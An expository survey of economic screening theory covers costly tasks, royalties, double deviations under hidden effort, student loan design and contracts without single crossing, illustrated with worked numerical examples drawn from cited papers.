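A medical certificate makes exaggeration impossible. A principal without such evidence may still be able to discourage it by requiring an unpleasant task that some types dislike more than others. Yang (2025), in a later version of *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, studies when such tasks are worth using. They are wasteful in themselves, so the principal would never require one if it knew the agent's type.

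Suppose a low-risk customer would pay 1 to avoid a full wait in line and a high-risk customer would pay nothing, perhaps because he is unemployed. The insurer offers full insurance for 2, and half coverage for 0.5 with half the wait. The low-risk customer gains nothing from either contract and the high-risk customer gains 1 from either, so each is willing to take the contract the insurer intends for him. The insurer can therefore give the high-risk customer less insurance than the low-risk customer, which it could not do with cash payments alone.

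If the high-risk customer costs 4 to serve, the insurer earns 0.25 on average from this menu, compared with zero without the queue. It can earn more by offering 1 in cash, with no insurance, to anyone who waits the full time. Only the high-risk customer gains by waiting, so the queue works like the medical certificate, and the insurer earns the same 0.5.

If the high-risk customer costs 2.5, the half-coverage menu is still truthful but earns 0.625, less than the 0.75 earned by selling full insurance to everyone at 2.

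The insurer could instead use a flight of stairs, which a high-risk customer would pay 1 to avoid and a low-risk customer doesn't mind climbing. If insuring a high-risk customer costs 2.5, the insurer can sell full insurance for 2 to anyone who climbs the stairs. High-risk customers stay away, and the insurer earns 1 on average. Unlike the queue, which deters low-risk customers from posing as high-risk, the stairs deter high-risk customers from posing as low-risk.

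### Why the seller can ignore exaggeration

Yang's *downward-sufficiency theorem* gives conditions under which the queue can't help. It applies to ordinary screening problems with cash payments and single crossing, whatever the distribution of types. It also requires the *surplus condition*, which holds if a larger allocation that creates more surplus than a smaller one for some type also does so for every higher type. Under these conditions, a seller who deters only understatement has an optimal menu in which nobody gains by exaggerating either.

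The insurance example satisfies the surplus condition if the high-risk customer costs less to serve than the 3 he would pay. The condition always holds if the buyer's type doesn't affect the cost of serving him, so it covers ordinary problems that need ironing.

The seller has to deter every understatement, including large ones. In the device example, a seller who deterred only small understatements would end up with the type-by-type menu, which is not truthful.

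Yang proves that an allocation with a dip can't be optimal if the seller deters only understatement. Suppose a middle type gets less than some lower type. Higher types who consider understating would rather imitate the lower type, so the middle type's allocation doesn't affect anyone else's rent. The seller can therefore choose it purely to maximise surplus. Since she chose the smaller allocation, it must create at least as much surplus for the middle type as the larger one would.

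By the surplus condition, the same is true for the lower type. The seller can therefore cut the lower type's allocation to the middle type's level without losing surplus. This reduces the rents of all higher types, so the original menu was not optimal. Once the allocation never falls as type rises, the usual price formula ensures that no type gains by reporting a higher or lower one.

### Which tasks are worth requiring?

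Yang uses the theorem to show that a task is useless if higher types tend to dislike it less. In any menu that requires the task, the seller can replace it with a cash charge equal to what the type meant to perform it would pay to avoid it. Truthful buyers are as well off as before, and the seller collects money that the task would have wasted. A higher type who imitates a lower one is worse off than before, because the charge is more than he would have paid to avoid the task, so buyers still have no reason to understate their types. They may now gain by exaggerating, but by the theorem the seller can find a menu at least as profitable in which they don't.

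The same reasoning applies to an employer that faces no competition for workers. Abler workers tend to find both the job and the study for a credential easier, so the employer gains nothing by requiring one. But in Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, firms compete for workers, and credentials separate abler workers from less able ones. Competition gives abler workers better alternatives, so the employer has to worry about less able workers exaggerating their ability.

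If higher types tend to dislike the task more, Yang shows that there are always some preferences for which requiring it raises profit. A royalty backed by audits fits this description, because a buyer with better prospects expects to pay more in royalties and so dislikes them more. The royalty itself only moves money from the buyer to the seller, so the waste is the cost of the audit.

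## What changes when the buyer can influence the income?

When the buyer can work to raise his income, a royalty makes him work less, and the seller has more difficulty getting him to report his type truthfully. The buyer can choose a contract meant for another type and then adjust his effort to suit it. The type-by-type solution can therefore fail to induce truthful reporting even if it is monotone in type and every contract in it satisfies double monotonicity. The seller faces both *moral hazard*, because the buyer's effort is hidden, and *adverse selection*, because his type is hidden.

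### Royalties that discourage effort

Suppose the buyer can add e million dollars to his income through effort that costs him e²/8 million. The seller sees the income but not the effort. A buyer who pays no royalty chooses e = 4. With a royalty at rate s, he keeps 1 − s of each dollar, so he chooses e = 4(1 − s). The lower effort reduces the surplus by 2s² million, while the royalty recovers sh(θ) in rents, where h is the inverse hazard rate. The seller's best rate is therefore h(θ)/4.

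If types are spread evenly from 4 to 6 million, this rate is (6 − θ)/4, which falls from 50% for the lowest type to zero for the highest, the same rates as in the earlier example of a truthful menu. The seller chooses rates in between because the cost of a royalty here grows with the square of its rate, whereas in the audit model she charged either the highest permitted rate or nothing. This may help explain royalties as low as Cardiva's 5%.

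The menu is still truthful because a buyer who keeps a share k of his income gains 2k² million from his effort, whatever his type, and the seller adds that amount to the up-front price. The problem is harder when effort is less of a burden for some types than for others.

### Lying and then working harder

In a *double deviation*, the buyer misreports their type and then chooses a different effort from the one the seller intended for the reported type. A buyer may gain from this even if no buyer gains from misreporting alone or from changing effort alone.

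*Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an employer hires a worker whose cost of effort only the worker knows. The worker can do nothing, which earns the employer nothing, or take one of three actions. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Action | Units of effort | Income for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 100 or 300, equally likely |
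| 3 | 5.5 | 300 |

Each unit of effort costs the worker between 0 and 10. About 87% of workers have costs below 1, about 6.5% have costs between 1 and 4, and the rest have higher costs. A low cost corresponds to a high type in the earlier models. The type-by-type solution is action 3 for costs below 1, action 2 from 1 to 4, action 1 from 4 to 9, and nothing above 9.

Effort never rises with cost, so the employer could implement this assignment if she could see which action the worker took. She would pay 9 for action 1, 17 for action 2 and 19.5 for action 3.

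When she sees only the income, she has to motivate action 2 with a bonus for earning 300 instead of 100. For a worker with a cost of 4, moving from action 1 to action 2 costs 8 and gives him an even chance of the bonus, so the bonus must be at least 16. If his average pay is 17, he must get at least 25 when income is 300 and at most 9 when it is 100.

A worker with a cost of 1 needs a much smaller bonus. Action 3 costs him only 2.5 more than action 2, so a bonus above 5 would make him work harder than the employer intends. His average pay for action 2 must also be 17, or one of the two workers would take the other's contract. He ends up with 17 − 3 = 14.

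| What the worker with a cost of 1 does | His gain after effort |
|---|---|
| Reports truthfully and takes action 2 | 14 |
| Claims a cost of 4 and takes action 2 | 14 |
| Reports truthfully and takes action 3 | At most 14 |
| Claims a cost of 4 and takes action 3 | At least 19.5 |

Only the double deviation is profitable. Workers with costs below 1 would gain from the same lie, because they would get at least 25 for action 3 instead of 19.5.

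The inequality that fails is the integral condition for truthful reporting, with effort in place of the buyer's stake. For the worker with a cost of 1 not to claim a cost of 4, we need

∫ [e(z) − ê(z)] dz ≥ 0, with the integral running from 1 to 4.

Here e(z) is the effort the employer assigns to a worker with cost z, and ê(z) is the effort that worker would choose under the contract for a cost of 4. With a bonus of 16 under that contract, everyone with a cost below 3.2 would choose action 3, which takes 2.5 more units of effort than action 2. The integral is therefore −2.5 × 2.2 = −5.5, which matches the worker's gain of 5.5 from lying.

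Alon and colleagues attribute the difference from ordinary screening to the shape of the worker's payoff. If his effort is fixed, a contract's value to him falls in a straight line as his cost rises. If he can adjust his effort, the value follows a curve that bends upwards, so the contract is worth more to workers far from the intended type than it would be with fixed effort.

Double monotonicity doesn't help. The contract for a cost of 4 could pay the worker nothing at an income of zero, 9 at 100 and 25 at 300, so both the worker's pay and the employer's share would rise with income.

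### Limited liability and simple commissions

Alon and colleagues assume limited liability, which here means the worker's pay is never negative. The counterexample doesn't depend on this assumption, because the employer could lower both payments by the same amount without changing the bonus.

Limited liability complicates the search for the best contract. A bonus of 16 that a worker earns half the time costs at least 8 on average if he can't pay anything back when he fails to earn it. The employer may therefore be unable to offer the bonuses she wants while keeping the worst type's rent at zero. Leaving that type a rent raises everyone's pay, which allows larger bonuses and therefore different actions. With cash payments, by contrast, the seller could set the lowest type's rent to zero before choosing the allocation.

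Although the type-by-type solution fails in this example, the employer loses very little. With a flat commission of 7.5% of income, workers take action 3 if their costs are below 3, action 2 if they are between 3 and 3.75, action 1 if they are between 3.75 and 7.5, and no action above that. The employer earns about 260,400 dollars on average. If workers followed the type-by-type solution, the employer would earn 260,800, and no contract can give the employer more.

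Alon and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee that holds more generally. If costs start at zero and their density never rises, the best commission earns at least half as much as the best menu. But when the employer knows the worker's cost almost exactly, a commission's share of the best profit can fall in inverse proportion to the number of actions.

### Working out what a liar would do

To find out whether a menu is truthful, the principal needs to know how much effort each type would choose after each possible lie. Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025), in *Who and How?*, make this manageable by letting the agent produce any distribution of income, at a cost that depends on his type and varies smoothly with the distribution.

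When the agent has only a few possible actions, many contracts can motivate the same one, and each gives liars different opportunities. It helps if he can instead adjust the probability of every income a little, because a contract then makes him choose a given distribution only if its payments match his marginal costs. The distribution therefore determines the payments at every income it can produce, up to a constant, and the envelope formula determines the constant. The principal can then work out each liar's best effort and check the integral condition. Castro-Pires and colleagues prove that these steps give an exact test.

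They also give a simpler sufficient test for the case in which types differ only by a factor that multiplies all effort costs. No type gains from lying if a buyer who overstates his type would choose a distribution with a higher effort cost than he would if truthful, and one who understates it would choose a distribution with a lower effort cost. When the contracts are bonuses for success, the condition is that the bonus never falls as the type rises.

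A version of the paper's example with made-up numbers shows how double monotonicity differs from ordinary monotonicity. Success is worth 1 million dollars to the principal. The agent's type θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an agent of type θ can succeed with probability p at a cost of (3 − e^θ)p²/3 million dollars. In the type-by-type solution, the lowest type succeeds half the time, the median type 69% of the time, and the top 27% of types every time. The principal could implement this solution if she could observe p.

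With hidden effort she has to pay for success, and the bonus that motivates the intended effort is

1/(1 + r(θ)h(θ)) million dollars,

where r is the proportional rate at which the agent's costs fall as his type rises. For the lowest type the bonus is 667,000 dollars, but for the median type it is 621,000. Higher types need less of a push to reach their targets, and the targets don't rise fast enough to offset this. Agents would swap contracts whatever fixed pay the principal attached to each. The best repair is to offer everyone the same bonus of about 632,000 dollars. Castro-Pires and colleagues also end up with a single contract in the case they illustrate.

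This kind of problem avoids ironing only if r(θ)h(θ) never rises with the type, which is a stronger condition than the usual regularity. In the example, the virtual cost of success falls steadily with the type, so the problem is regular, but r(θ)h(θ) rises from 0.5 for the lowest type to 0.61 for the median.

Hidden effort makes no difference if a predictable income is the easiest kind for the agent to produce. The principal then sets an income target for each type and pays the agent only if he reaches it. Since he can hit the target for certain, missing it proves that he chose a different effort. Castro-Pires and colleagues show that regularity is again enough to ensure that agents report truthfully under the type-by-type solution.

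### When one contract is enough

Economic theory often recommends menus of contracts in procurement, but governments and firms rarely offer them. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, argue that hidden effort and limited liability may be the reason. They show that a single contract is optimal for a risk-neutral agent if all types agree on which contracts give stronger incentives. All types always agree when there are only two possible incomes, because the contract with the larger bonus gives the stronger incentive.

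Suppose a project earns 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An employer offers a choice of two contracts. One pays 40 for success, and the other pays 10 regardless of the outcome plus 20 for success. A worker succeeds 40% of the time, or 50% with extra effort that costs him 3. He chooses the second contract and makes no extra effort. He expects to be paid 18, which leaves the employer 22 on average.

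Now suppose the employer withdraws the second contract. At his old effort, the worker would expect only 16 under the remaining contract. The extra effort would raise his expected pay by 4, so he makes it. He earns 20 on average and the employer keeps 30.

The proof follows the same steps with any number of types. Holding effort fixed, each agent had picked the contract that paid him most, so taking away the alternatives can only save the principal money. The larger bonus also makes agents work harder, which benefits the principal as long as the bonus is smaller than the income it produces. Nobody quits, because under limited liability an agent who does nothing can't lose money.

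Two examples from the paper show that the result depends on effort being hidden and on agents agreeing about which contract gives the stronger incentive. In the first, the employer can see effort. Type A succeeds two thirds of the time at an effort cost of 1, and type B one third of the time at a cost of 2/3. Provided they work, she pays A 1.5 for success and B a flat 2/3. Neither type keeps any rent or wants the other's terms. If effort were hidden, both would take the flat payment and do nothing. In the second, the agents are specialists whose effort makes different incomes more likely, so they rank the contracts' incentives differently. The employer then offers each agent a contract that pays only for the income he specialises in.

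Double monotonicity can restore the agreement between types. Gottlieb and Moreira consider an agent who either works or doesn't, and assume that higher types find work easier and that working improves their income prospects more. Because double monotonicity prevents the agent's pay from falling as income rises, any contract that makes one type work also makes every higher type work. A single contract is then optimal, however many income levels are possible. If higher incomes are also stronger evidence of work, the principal's best claim is ordinary debt, as in Innes's model without private types.

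Liu (2025), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection*, studies two types of agent who can choose any distribution of income. The contracts satisfy limited liability but not necessarily double monotonicity. Liu finds that either a single contract is optimal, or the principal has to narrow the range of incomes that at least one contract rewards. The principal might stop rewarding the less productive type for very high incomes, or the more productive type for low ones. This makes the narrowed contract less attractive to the other type but can also prevent agents from producing income most efficiently.

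In Liu's model, the more productive type never gets the larger bonus, while Castro-Pires and colleagues find that bonuses must rise with the type. The difference comes from limited liability. Without it, the principal can combine a large bonus with low or negative fixed pay, which only a productive agent will accept. Limited liability prevents this, so a large bonus attracts every type. If effort costs rise faster than income, a single contract is optimal exactly when a principal who could see the types would not give the less productive type a larger bonus.

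### Why risk aversion rules out the type-by-type method

Subtracting rents to get a virtual value makes sense if a dollar of rent always costs the principal one dollar and is worth the same to every agent. A risk-averse agent gains less utility from each extra dollar of pay than from the last, so giving him more utility costs more if he is already well paid. How well paid he is depends on his rent, which depends on the contracts for all the types below him. The principal therefore has to consider those contracts when choosing his, so Castro-Pires and colleagues have to give up type-by-type maximisation when they turn to risk-averse agents.

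The envelope formula and the integral condition still hold, but they now concern utility instead of money. The principal can no longer work out an agent's average cost from his utility alone, because she has to compensate him for any risk in his pay.

The argument for a single contract also no longer holds. Gottlieb and Moreira point out that removing the contracts with small bonuses still makes agents work harder, but exposes them to more risk. Even a seller who knew the buyer's type might now want a royalty, because the buyer pays less when his income is low.

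### Student loans with two kinds of student

Student loans combine all of these problems, because students know more than the lender about their prospects, choose how hard to work, and dislike risk. In Gary-Bobo and Trannoy (2013), *Optimal Student Loans and Graduate Tax under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, a government lends to talented and less talented students to maximise a weighted average of their utilities while balancing its budget. Each student either succeeds or fails in the labour market, and effort raises the chance of success.

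To make a student work, the government must leave him better off if he succeeds than if he fails. The gap in utility must be at least the cost of his effort divided by the increase in his chance of success. Suppose effort costs 0.1 units of utility and raises a less talented student's chance of success from 40% to 60% and a talented student's from 50% to 80%. The minimum gaps are then 0.5 for the less talented student and 0.33 for the talented one. If utility is the logarithm of income, the less talented student must have at least 65% more income after success than after failure, and the talented student at least 40% more.

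The government can't offer talented students this smaller gap, because truthful reporting requires them to bear at least as much risk as the others. If the weights on the two groups are close to their shares of the population, the best solution gives both groups the larger gap. Talented students who succeed then have the same income after repayments as other students who succeed, and the same is true of those who fail. Talented students still do better on average because they succeed more often. If the government puts enough extra weight on them, it offers them a separate contract with more income after success and less after failure.

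Gary-Bobo and Trannoy write out the constraint against each double deviation and prove that the government can ignore all of them. A student who poses as the other type and then shirks gives up the reward for success in that type's contract. Every contract has a gap large enough to make both types work, so this student would do better to keep working, and the ordinary constraint already deters posing as the other type while working. The proof assumes that less talented students need at least as large a gap as talented ones. It works because the government wants the same high effort from everyone, whereas the employer in the counterexample wanted different actions from different workers.

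They also prove that their solution from the first-order conditions is optimal. They treat the students' utilities as the choice variables, which makes the incentive constraints linear and the cost of providing utility convex, so any solution to the first-order conditions is the best one overall. However, they assume, without comparing the alternatives, that high effort from both types is worth its cost.

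In a fuller version of the model, graduates can also choose an easier job with lower pay, which adds an income tax problem. Gary-Bobo and Trannoy find that combining an income tax that doesn't depend on education with loan repayments that don't depend on income generally can't achieve the best outcome, so repayments have to depend on income.

### Repayments over a full range of incomes

Findeisen and Sachs (2016), in *Education and Optimal Dynamic Taxation*, reach the same conclusion in a model with a continuous range of wages. Students have high or low ability and decide whether to go to college. They then learn their wage, which depends partly on luck, and choose how much to work. The government sees their education and income but not their ability, wage or effort.

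A student could misreport his ability and later misreport his wage, but Findeisen and Sachs can check the two reports separately. Once he knows his wage, his ability no longer affects his choices, so an earlier lie doesn't make a later one more tempting. They also give conditions under which the government only needs to stop high-ability students from posing as low-ability ones.

Getting buyers to report their wages truthfully is a screening problem with a continuum of types, and Findeisen and Sachs check its first-order solution only numerically. They impose the envelope condition, solve the problem, and then check that income never falls as the wage rises. This holds in their simulations, but they don't prove it for other wage distributions or preferences.

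The calibration uses earnings data for white American men born between 1957 and 1964. The best loan covers fees and living costs during college and is worth about $144,000. A graduate repays about $1,000 a year at the lowest incomes and roughly another $1,000 for each $10,000 he earns, up to an income of about $70,000. Above that, the repayment is almost flat and falls slightly over some range. The average return on the loan is 2.2% a year, compared with a market rate of 4%.

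This schedule looks like a capped royalty, although its purpose is insurance and redistribution rather than saving on audits. The small decline at high incomes violates double monotonicity, and in theory the best repayment could fall much more. Findeisen and Sachs estimate that making repayments depend on income is worth 0.2% to 0.6% of lifetime consumption. Much of this gain remains even if repayments can never fall as income rises and can never exceed the value of the loan.

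## What happens when single crossing fails?

If single crossing fails, the seller may be unable to implement an allocation that rises with the type, but able to implement one that rises and then falls. Deterring every small lie may also not be enough to deter large ones. Income-contingent payments can cause these problems even if every contract on the menu satisfies double monotonicity.

### Two royalties that sort types out of order

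Suppose three types of buyer are certain to earn 0, 1 million and 2 million dollars from an asset. Under contract A, the buyer keeps the first million he earns and the seller takes the rest. Under contract B, the seller takes the first million and the buyer keeps the rest. Both contracts are double monotone. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Buyer's income | He keeps under A | He keeps under B | He would pay for A instead of B |
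|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If A costs half a million more up front than B, the middle type chooses A and the other two choose B. Each type prefers its choice by half a million, so a little randomness in income would not change any of the choices.

Only the middle type cares which million he keeps, because the low type earns neither and the high type earns both. The premium a buyer will pay for A therefore rises with his type and then falls, which violates single crossing because the premium would have to move in one direction. So monotonicity in income doesn't guarantee single crossing in type.

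Without single crossing, a monotone assignment may not be implementable, and an implementable assignment may not be monotone. If we count A as the larger contract, giving B to the two lower types and A to the highest is monotone. But no prices implement it, because the middle type will take B only if A costs at least 1 million more than B, and the high type will take A only if it costs no more than B. If we count B as the larger contract, giving A to the lowest type and B to the others is monotone but fails in the same way. The assignment that can be implemented gives A to the middle type and B to the other two, and it is not monotone in either order.

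Linear royalties can't produce this pattern, because a larger stake is always worth more to a higher type.

### When only a large lie pays

Single crossing can also fail with cash payments. *Adverse Selection Without Single Crossing* (Schottmüller, 2011) gives the example of an airline with three types of passenger. With made-up numbers, leisure travellers value each unit of quality at 1 and luxury travellers at 3. Business travellers badly want legroom and internet access, so they value each of the first two units at 5 and any further units at 1 each. Economy class has a quality of 1, business class 2 and first class 5.

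If the airline worries only about passengers choosing the next class down, it charges 1 for economy, 6 for business class and 15 for first class. A luxury traveller then gains nothing from first class or business class but gains 2 from economy, so he flies economy. The upgrade from economy to business class costs 5 because business travellers value it that highly, but he values it at only 3. To keep him in first class, the airline has to cut the first-class fare to 13. Under single crossing, he would value that upgrade at least as much as business travellers do, so deterring passengers from choosing the next class down would have been enough.

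Schottmüller also points to cost estimates for savings and loan associations that Beard and colleagues published in 1991. One of the two technologies they identified had lower marginal costs at low output and higher marginal costs at high output.

With a continuum of types, the *global incentive function* measures how much a buyer loses by lying. Let v(q, θ) be the value of quantity q to type θ, and let v_θ be the rate at which this value rises with the type. By reporting truthfully instead of reporting r, type θ gains

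Φ(θ, r) = ∫ [v_θ(q(x), x) − v_θ(q(r), x)] dx, with the integral running from r to θ.

By the earlier integral condition, an allocation is implementable if and only if Φ is non-negative for every pair of types. Without single crossing, v_θ can rise with the quantity over one range and fall over another, so Φ can be negative even if the allocation never decreases.

Araujo and colleagues study problems in which a *dividing curve* separates these ranges. In the examples below, higher types value an extra unit more than lower types do at quantities above the curve, and less at quantities below it. To rule out small lies, the allocation therefore must not fall with type where it is above the curve, or rise with type where it is below.

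In their guiding example, a principal contracts with a firm for a quantity q. The firm's type is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the virtual surplus is θq − q²/2, so the type-by-type solution is q = θ. Suppose the dividing curve is at θ − 1/4. The solution rises with the type and is always above the curve, so no small lie pays. But a firm that understates its type by d loses

d²/8 − d³/6,

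which is negative if d is more than 3/4. The highest type gains 1/24 by claiming to be the lowest. At that type, the dividing curve is at 3/4, so most of the output that separates the two contracts is output that a slightly higher type values less.

### From U-shaped to monotone contracts

Research on this problem began with contracts that are not monotone. Moreira and Araujo (2001), in *Adverse selection problems without the Spence-Mirrlees condition*, found that contracts can jump even under the monotone hazard rate condition. (The Spence-Mirrlees condition is another name for single crossing.) The journal version (Araujo and Moreira, 2010) fully characterises the best contract when quantities may fall and then rise with the type.

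In such a contract, two types that are far apart can choose the same quantity, as the outer types do in the royalty example. If quantities vary smoothly around that point, both types must value an extra unit equally, because they face the same price list and each chooses the quantity where his marginal value equals the marginal price. Araujo and Moreira also found that the principal should make the same trade-off between distortion and rent for both types.

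Schottmüller studied the case where the best quantities rise with the type. Large lies can then be tempting between types who choose different contracts, which makes these lies harder to track. If the allocation stays above the dividing curve, only understatements can be tempting. The principal can deter them by giving larger quantities to the types in between, which makes rents rise faster, so the higher type gets more if he is honest.

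This works against the usual downward distortion. Quantities can exceed the efficient level, even for the highest type, who gets the efficient quantity under single crossing. The published version, *Adverse selection without single crossing* (Schottmüller, 2015), shows that this can happen for every type at once.

Schottmüller also gave conditions under which the best contract has no jumps, but Araujo, Vieira and Parra noted in a 2022 corrigendum that one step of the proof needed a further argument. Their 2026 paper supplies that argument under an extra condition.

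### The cheapest way to deter a large lie

In the guiding example, the principal could deter the highest type by raising every quantity by 1/12. That would cost her about 0.0035 of the 0.1667 she would earn from the type-by-type solution if firms were truthful. The best contract costs her only 0.0015. It sets the quantity at 5/28, or about 0.179, for every type below 1/7 and at θ + 1/28 for all other types.

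The lowest types get larger contracts than in the type-by-type solution. Under single crossing, a seller would instead shrink small contracts to make them less tempting to higher types. Here, at output levels near 5/28, the lowest type values extra output more than the highest type does. The principal can therefore enlarge the low contract, charge the lowest type for the increase, and make the contract less attractive to the highest type. Unlike in ordinary ironing, the type-by-type solution rises everywhere, and the principal pools types to deter a large misreport.

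To decide how much to raise each quantity, Araujo and colleagues use the *distortion-rent ratio*. This is the virtual surplus the principal loses by raising a type's quantity slightly, divided by the increase in the rent slope. In the example it is

(q − θ)/(q − θ + 1/4),

which equals 1/8 for every type above 1/7 on the best contract. If the ratio differed between two of these types, she could add rent where it was cheap, remove it where it was expensive and still deter the lie.

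The same ratio determines whether the best contract can jump. If the ratio rises with the quantity, the best contract has no jump. To see why, suppose a contract did jump, and the principal instead gave an intermediate quantity to the types on either side of the jump. Lowering the quantity just above the jump increases virtual surplus but flattens rents, and raising it just below does the reverse. Because the ratio rises with the quantity, she gains more virtual surplus per unit of rent above the jump than she loses below it. By choosing how many types to include on each side, she can increase her profit and also make large lies less tempting.

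This argument applies if the type-by-type solution stays above the dividing curve, and it compares only rising contracts that also stay above the curve. Araujo and colleagues don't know whether a jump could be optimal if the ratio fell with the quantity.

### Quantities that nobody is offered

A jump is unavoidable in many cases where the type-by-type solution crosses a flat dividing curve. Suppose the curve in the guiding example is at 1/2 for every type. The firm's value for q units is then

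v(q, θ) = θ[(q − 1/2)²/2 + 7/8] + q.

The last term is the same for every type. The bracketed term is the rate at which the value rises with the type, and it depends only on how far q is from 1/2. The standard proof for cash payments therefore still holds when the bracketed term replaces the quantity, so an allocation is implementable if and only if the distance between q and 1/2 never falls as the type rises.

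The type-by-type solution, q = θ, breaks this rule for types below 1/2, because q gets closer to 1/2 as θ rises. The principal would like each type's q to be |θ − 1/2| away from 1/2, on the same side as the type. This target distance falls from 1/2 to zero and then rises again, so she has to iron it.

Let c be the pooled distance. The pool includes every type from 0 up to 1/2 + c, where the target distance reaches c again. Her loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual and target distances, so c must equal the average target in the pool:

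c(1/2 + c) = 1/8 + c²/2.

The solution is c = (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.207. Types below 1/2 therefore get 0.293, types from 1/2 to 0.707 get 0.707, and higher types get q = θ.

The principal earns 0.160 from this contract. The best contract without a jump gives 1/2 to all types below 1/2 and θ to the rest, and it earns her 0.146. Starting from that contract, she gains by opening even a tiny gap around 1/2. All types value extra output almost equally there, so the gap hardly affects rents, but it brings nearly half of all firms closer to the quantity she wants for them. Araujo and colleagues prove that a jump beats every continuous contract whenever the type-by-type solution rises across a flat curve and a condition on the best single quantity holds.

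In one application, a monopolist's expert customers value improvements more than novices do when quality is already high, but less when it is low. The monopolist's best menu offers no quality between 0.376 and 0.624.

### Landing on the mirror

If the dividing curve slopes upwards and the type-by-type solution crosses it from below, the contract may again pool the low types and then jump to a quantity on the other side of the curve. Araujo and colleagues call this quantity the *mirror* of the pooled quantity. A type's rent would rise equally fast at both quantities.

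If the principal chose a quantity between the pooled one and its mirror, rents just above the jump would rise too slowly, and those types would claim to be in the pool. A quantity above the mirror would prevent this but distort output more. The mirror rises with the dividing curve, so the contracted quantity follows the mirror until it meets the type-by-type solution. Following the mirror is optimal after a given pool if the distortion-rent ratio doesn't increase along it and a concavity condition holds. If the ratio did increase, the principal might do better to set quantities above the mirror at first, where the ratio is lower, and below it later.

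The table gives the best contract for one dividing curve of each kind. The type-by-type solution is q = θ in every row and would earn 0.167 if firms were truthful. A single quantity for everyone would earn at most 0.125.

| Dividing curve | Best quantities | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| θ − 1/4 | 0.179 up to type 0.143, then θ + 0.036 | 0.165 |
| 1/2 | 0.293 up to type 0.5, 0.707 up to type 0.707, then θ | 0.160 |
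| 3/8 + θ/4 | 0.317 up to type 0.5, 0.433 + θ/2 up to type 0.866, then θ | 0.158 |
| 3θ/2 − 2/5 | 0.35 + 3θ/4 up to type 0.6, then 0.8 | 0.141 |

In the last row, the type-by-type solution crosses the curve from above. The highest type is then indifferent between his own contract and every contract on the rising part of the schedule.

### Proving that no other contract does better

These contracts come from first-order conditions, which compare a contract only with others of the same general shape. Araujo and colleagues therefore add a *certificate* that proves a contract is optimal among all implementable allocations, including those that decrease or jump.

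The certificate attaches a non-negative weight to each lie that the proposed contract only just deters. For any allocation, define the total as the principal's profit plus the weighted sum of Φ over these lies. An implementable allocation never has a negative Φ, so its total is at least its profit. The proposed contract has Φ equal to zero for all these lies, so its total equals its profit. If the proposed contract also maximises the total, no implementable allocation can earn more.

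The advantage of this method is that the principal can again optimise separately for each type, because the weights already account for the large lies. In the first row of the table, the weights add up to 1/8 and apply to the highest type's temptation to claim a type below 1/7. For any type above 1/7, the part of the total that depends on q is

θq − q²/2 + (1/8)[q²/2 − (θ − 1/4)q].

This function of q has a single peak at q = θ + 1/28, the quantity in the contract. The weight of 1/8 is the distortion-rent ratio derived earlier. A similar calculation covers the pooled types. The certificate also rules out any gain from lotteries over quantities.

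A contract without a certificate may still be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, the virtual surplus flattens at high quantities, and no weights of this kind can provide a certificate.

### A procurement problem and forty test cases

Schottmüller's 2015 article illustrates its algorithm with a principal who buys from suppliers of unknown scale θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0.25 to 0.5. Output q is worth 2.1θq to the principal and costs the supplier θq + q²/(2θ) − θ/10. The first term is overhead, which is higher for larger suppliers, and the second is congestion, which is lower for them. A larger supplier therefore has higher marginal costs if output is below θ² and lower marginal costs if it is above.

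The contract reported in that article earns 0.0613. The 2022 corrigendum gives one that earns 0.0642, about 5% more, but doesn't prove that it is the best. Araujo and colleagues' certificate shows that it is. This best contract assigns the same quantity to every supplier with a scale below 0.312, and above that scale the quantity rises with scale.

| Supplier's scale | Efficient output | Type-by-type solution | Best contract |
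|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.122 |
| 0.4 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.211 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.350 |

Every supplier produces more than the efficient amount, and the largest produces 27% more. The type-by-type solution is close to efficient, but the largest suppliers would claim to be small under it.

Araujo and colleagues also list all forty ways the dividing curve and the type-by-type solution can be arranged under their assumptions. The arrangements differ in which way each curve slopes, which side of the dividing curve has the usual ordering of types, whether the curves cross, and which is higher or steeper. They solve an example of each in which both curves are straight lines. They have exact or analytical certificates for 34 examples, partly numerical certificates for five, and only a numerical candidate for the remaining one, whose contract excludes some types.

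In two of the forty cases, the first proposed solution passed every numerical check, but the certificate failed and a further test found a better contract. The improvements were around 0.001 and 0.0001, too small for a grid search to detect.

### When a dollar matters differently to different buyers

All of these results assume quasi-linear utility. Tian and Hu (2024), in *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer*, drop this assumption, so the value of a dollar can depend on the buyer's type, his allocation and how much he has already paid. Single crossing then means that if a buyer strictly prefers a larger allocation at one price to a smaller one at another, every higher type does too, and the same holds for weak preference.

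Their main theorem also needs the *possibility of compensation*. For any buyer and any two allocations, some change in the payment must make up for switching from one to the other. This could fail if a buyer had too little money to pay for a much better allocation.

Given this condition, single crossing holds if and only if the seller can implement every monotone allocation starting from any payment she chooses for any one type. In the quasi-linear case, the starting payment doesn't matter because she can raise or lower all the prices together.

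To see why single crossing is necessary, suppose it fails for two types. The low type is willing to take the large allocation at a price of 10 instead of the small one at 4, but the high type strictly prefers the small one at these prices. If the small allocation stays at 4, the seller must charge at least 10 for the large one to keep the low type from switching to it, but less than 10 to attract the high type. So she can't price the small allocation at 4 and give it to the low type while giving the large one to the high type, even though this assignment is monotone.

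For the other direction, Tian and Hu fix one type's contract and set the next type's payment so that he is indifferent between his own contract and the first. They continue this way through any sequence of types. An allocation is implementable if no such sequence reaches a contract that the first type would strictly prefer to his own. Single crossing guarantees this for every monotone allocation.

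The proof doesn't require smooth utility or allocations. Guesnerie and Laffont needed both, and Nöldeke and Samuelson's 2018 version applied only to types and allocations on intervals of the real line. Tian and Hu also show that if there is no highest or lowest type, implementing every monotone allocation usually requires the possibility of compensation.

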